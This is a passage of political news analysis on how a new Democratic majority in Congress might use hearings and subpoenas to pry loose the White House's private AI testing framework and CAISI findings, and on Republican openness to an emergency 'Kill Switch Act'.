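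Committee chairs in the new majority can call hearings and issue subpoenas without him, so Democrats could demand the voluntary testing framework that the White House has kept private, or CAISI's unpublished findings on particular models. The White House could resist, and companies could ask to keep trade secrets out of the public record. Even so, Congress might learn more from a few closed hearings about how the informal reviews work than outsiders had learned since June.

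Democrats will still need Republican votes to pass a law. Trahan argued in December that her party couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver the protections voters wanted. Moran, a Republican, advised his party to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. His Kill Switch Act fits that description better than any of the December bills, and Guthrie's support suggests that an emergency power is the part of those bills most likely to win Republican votes.
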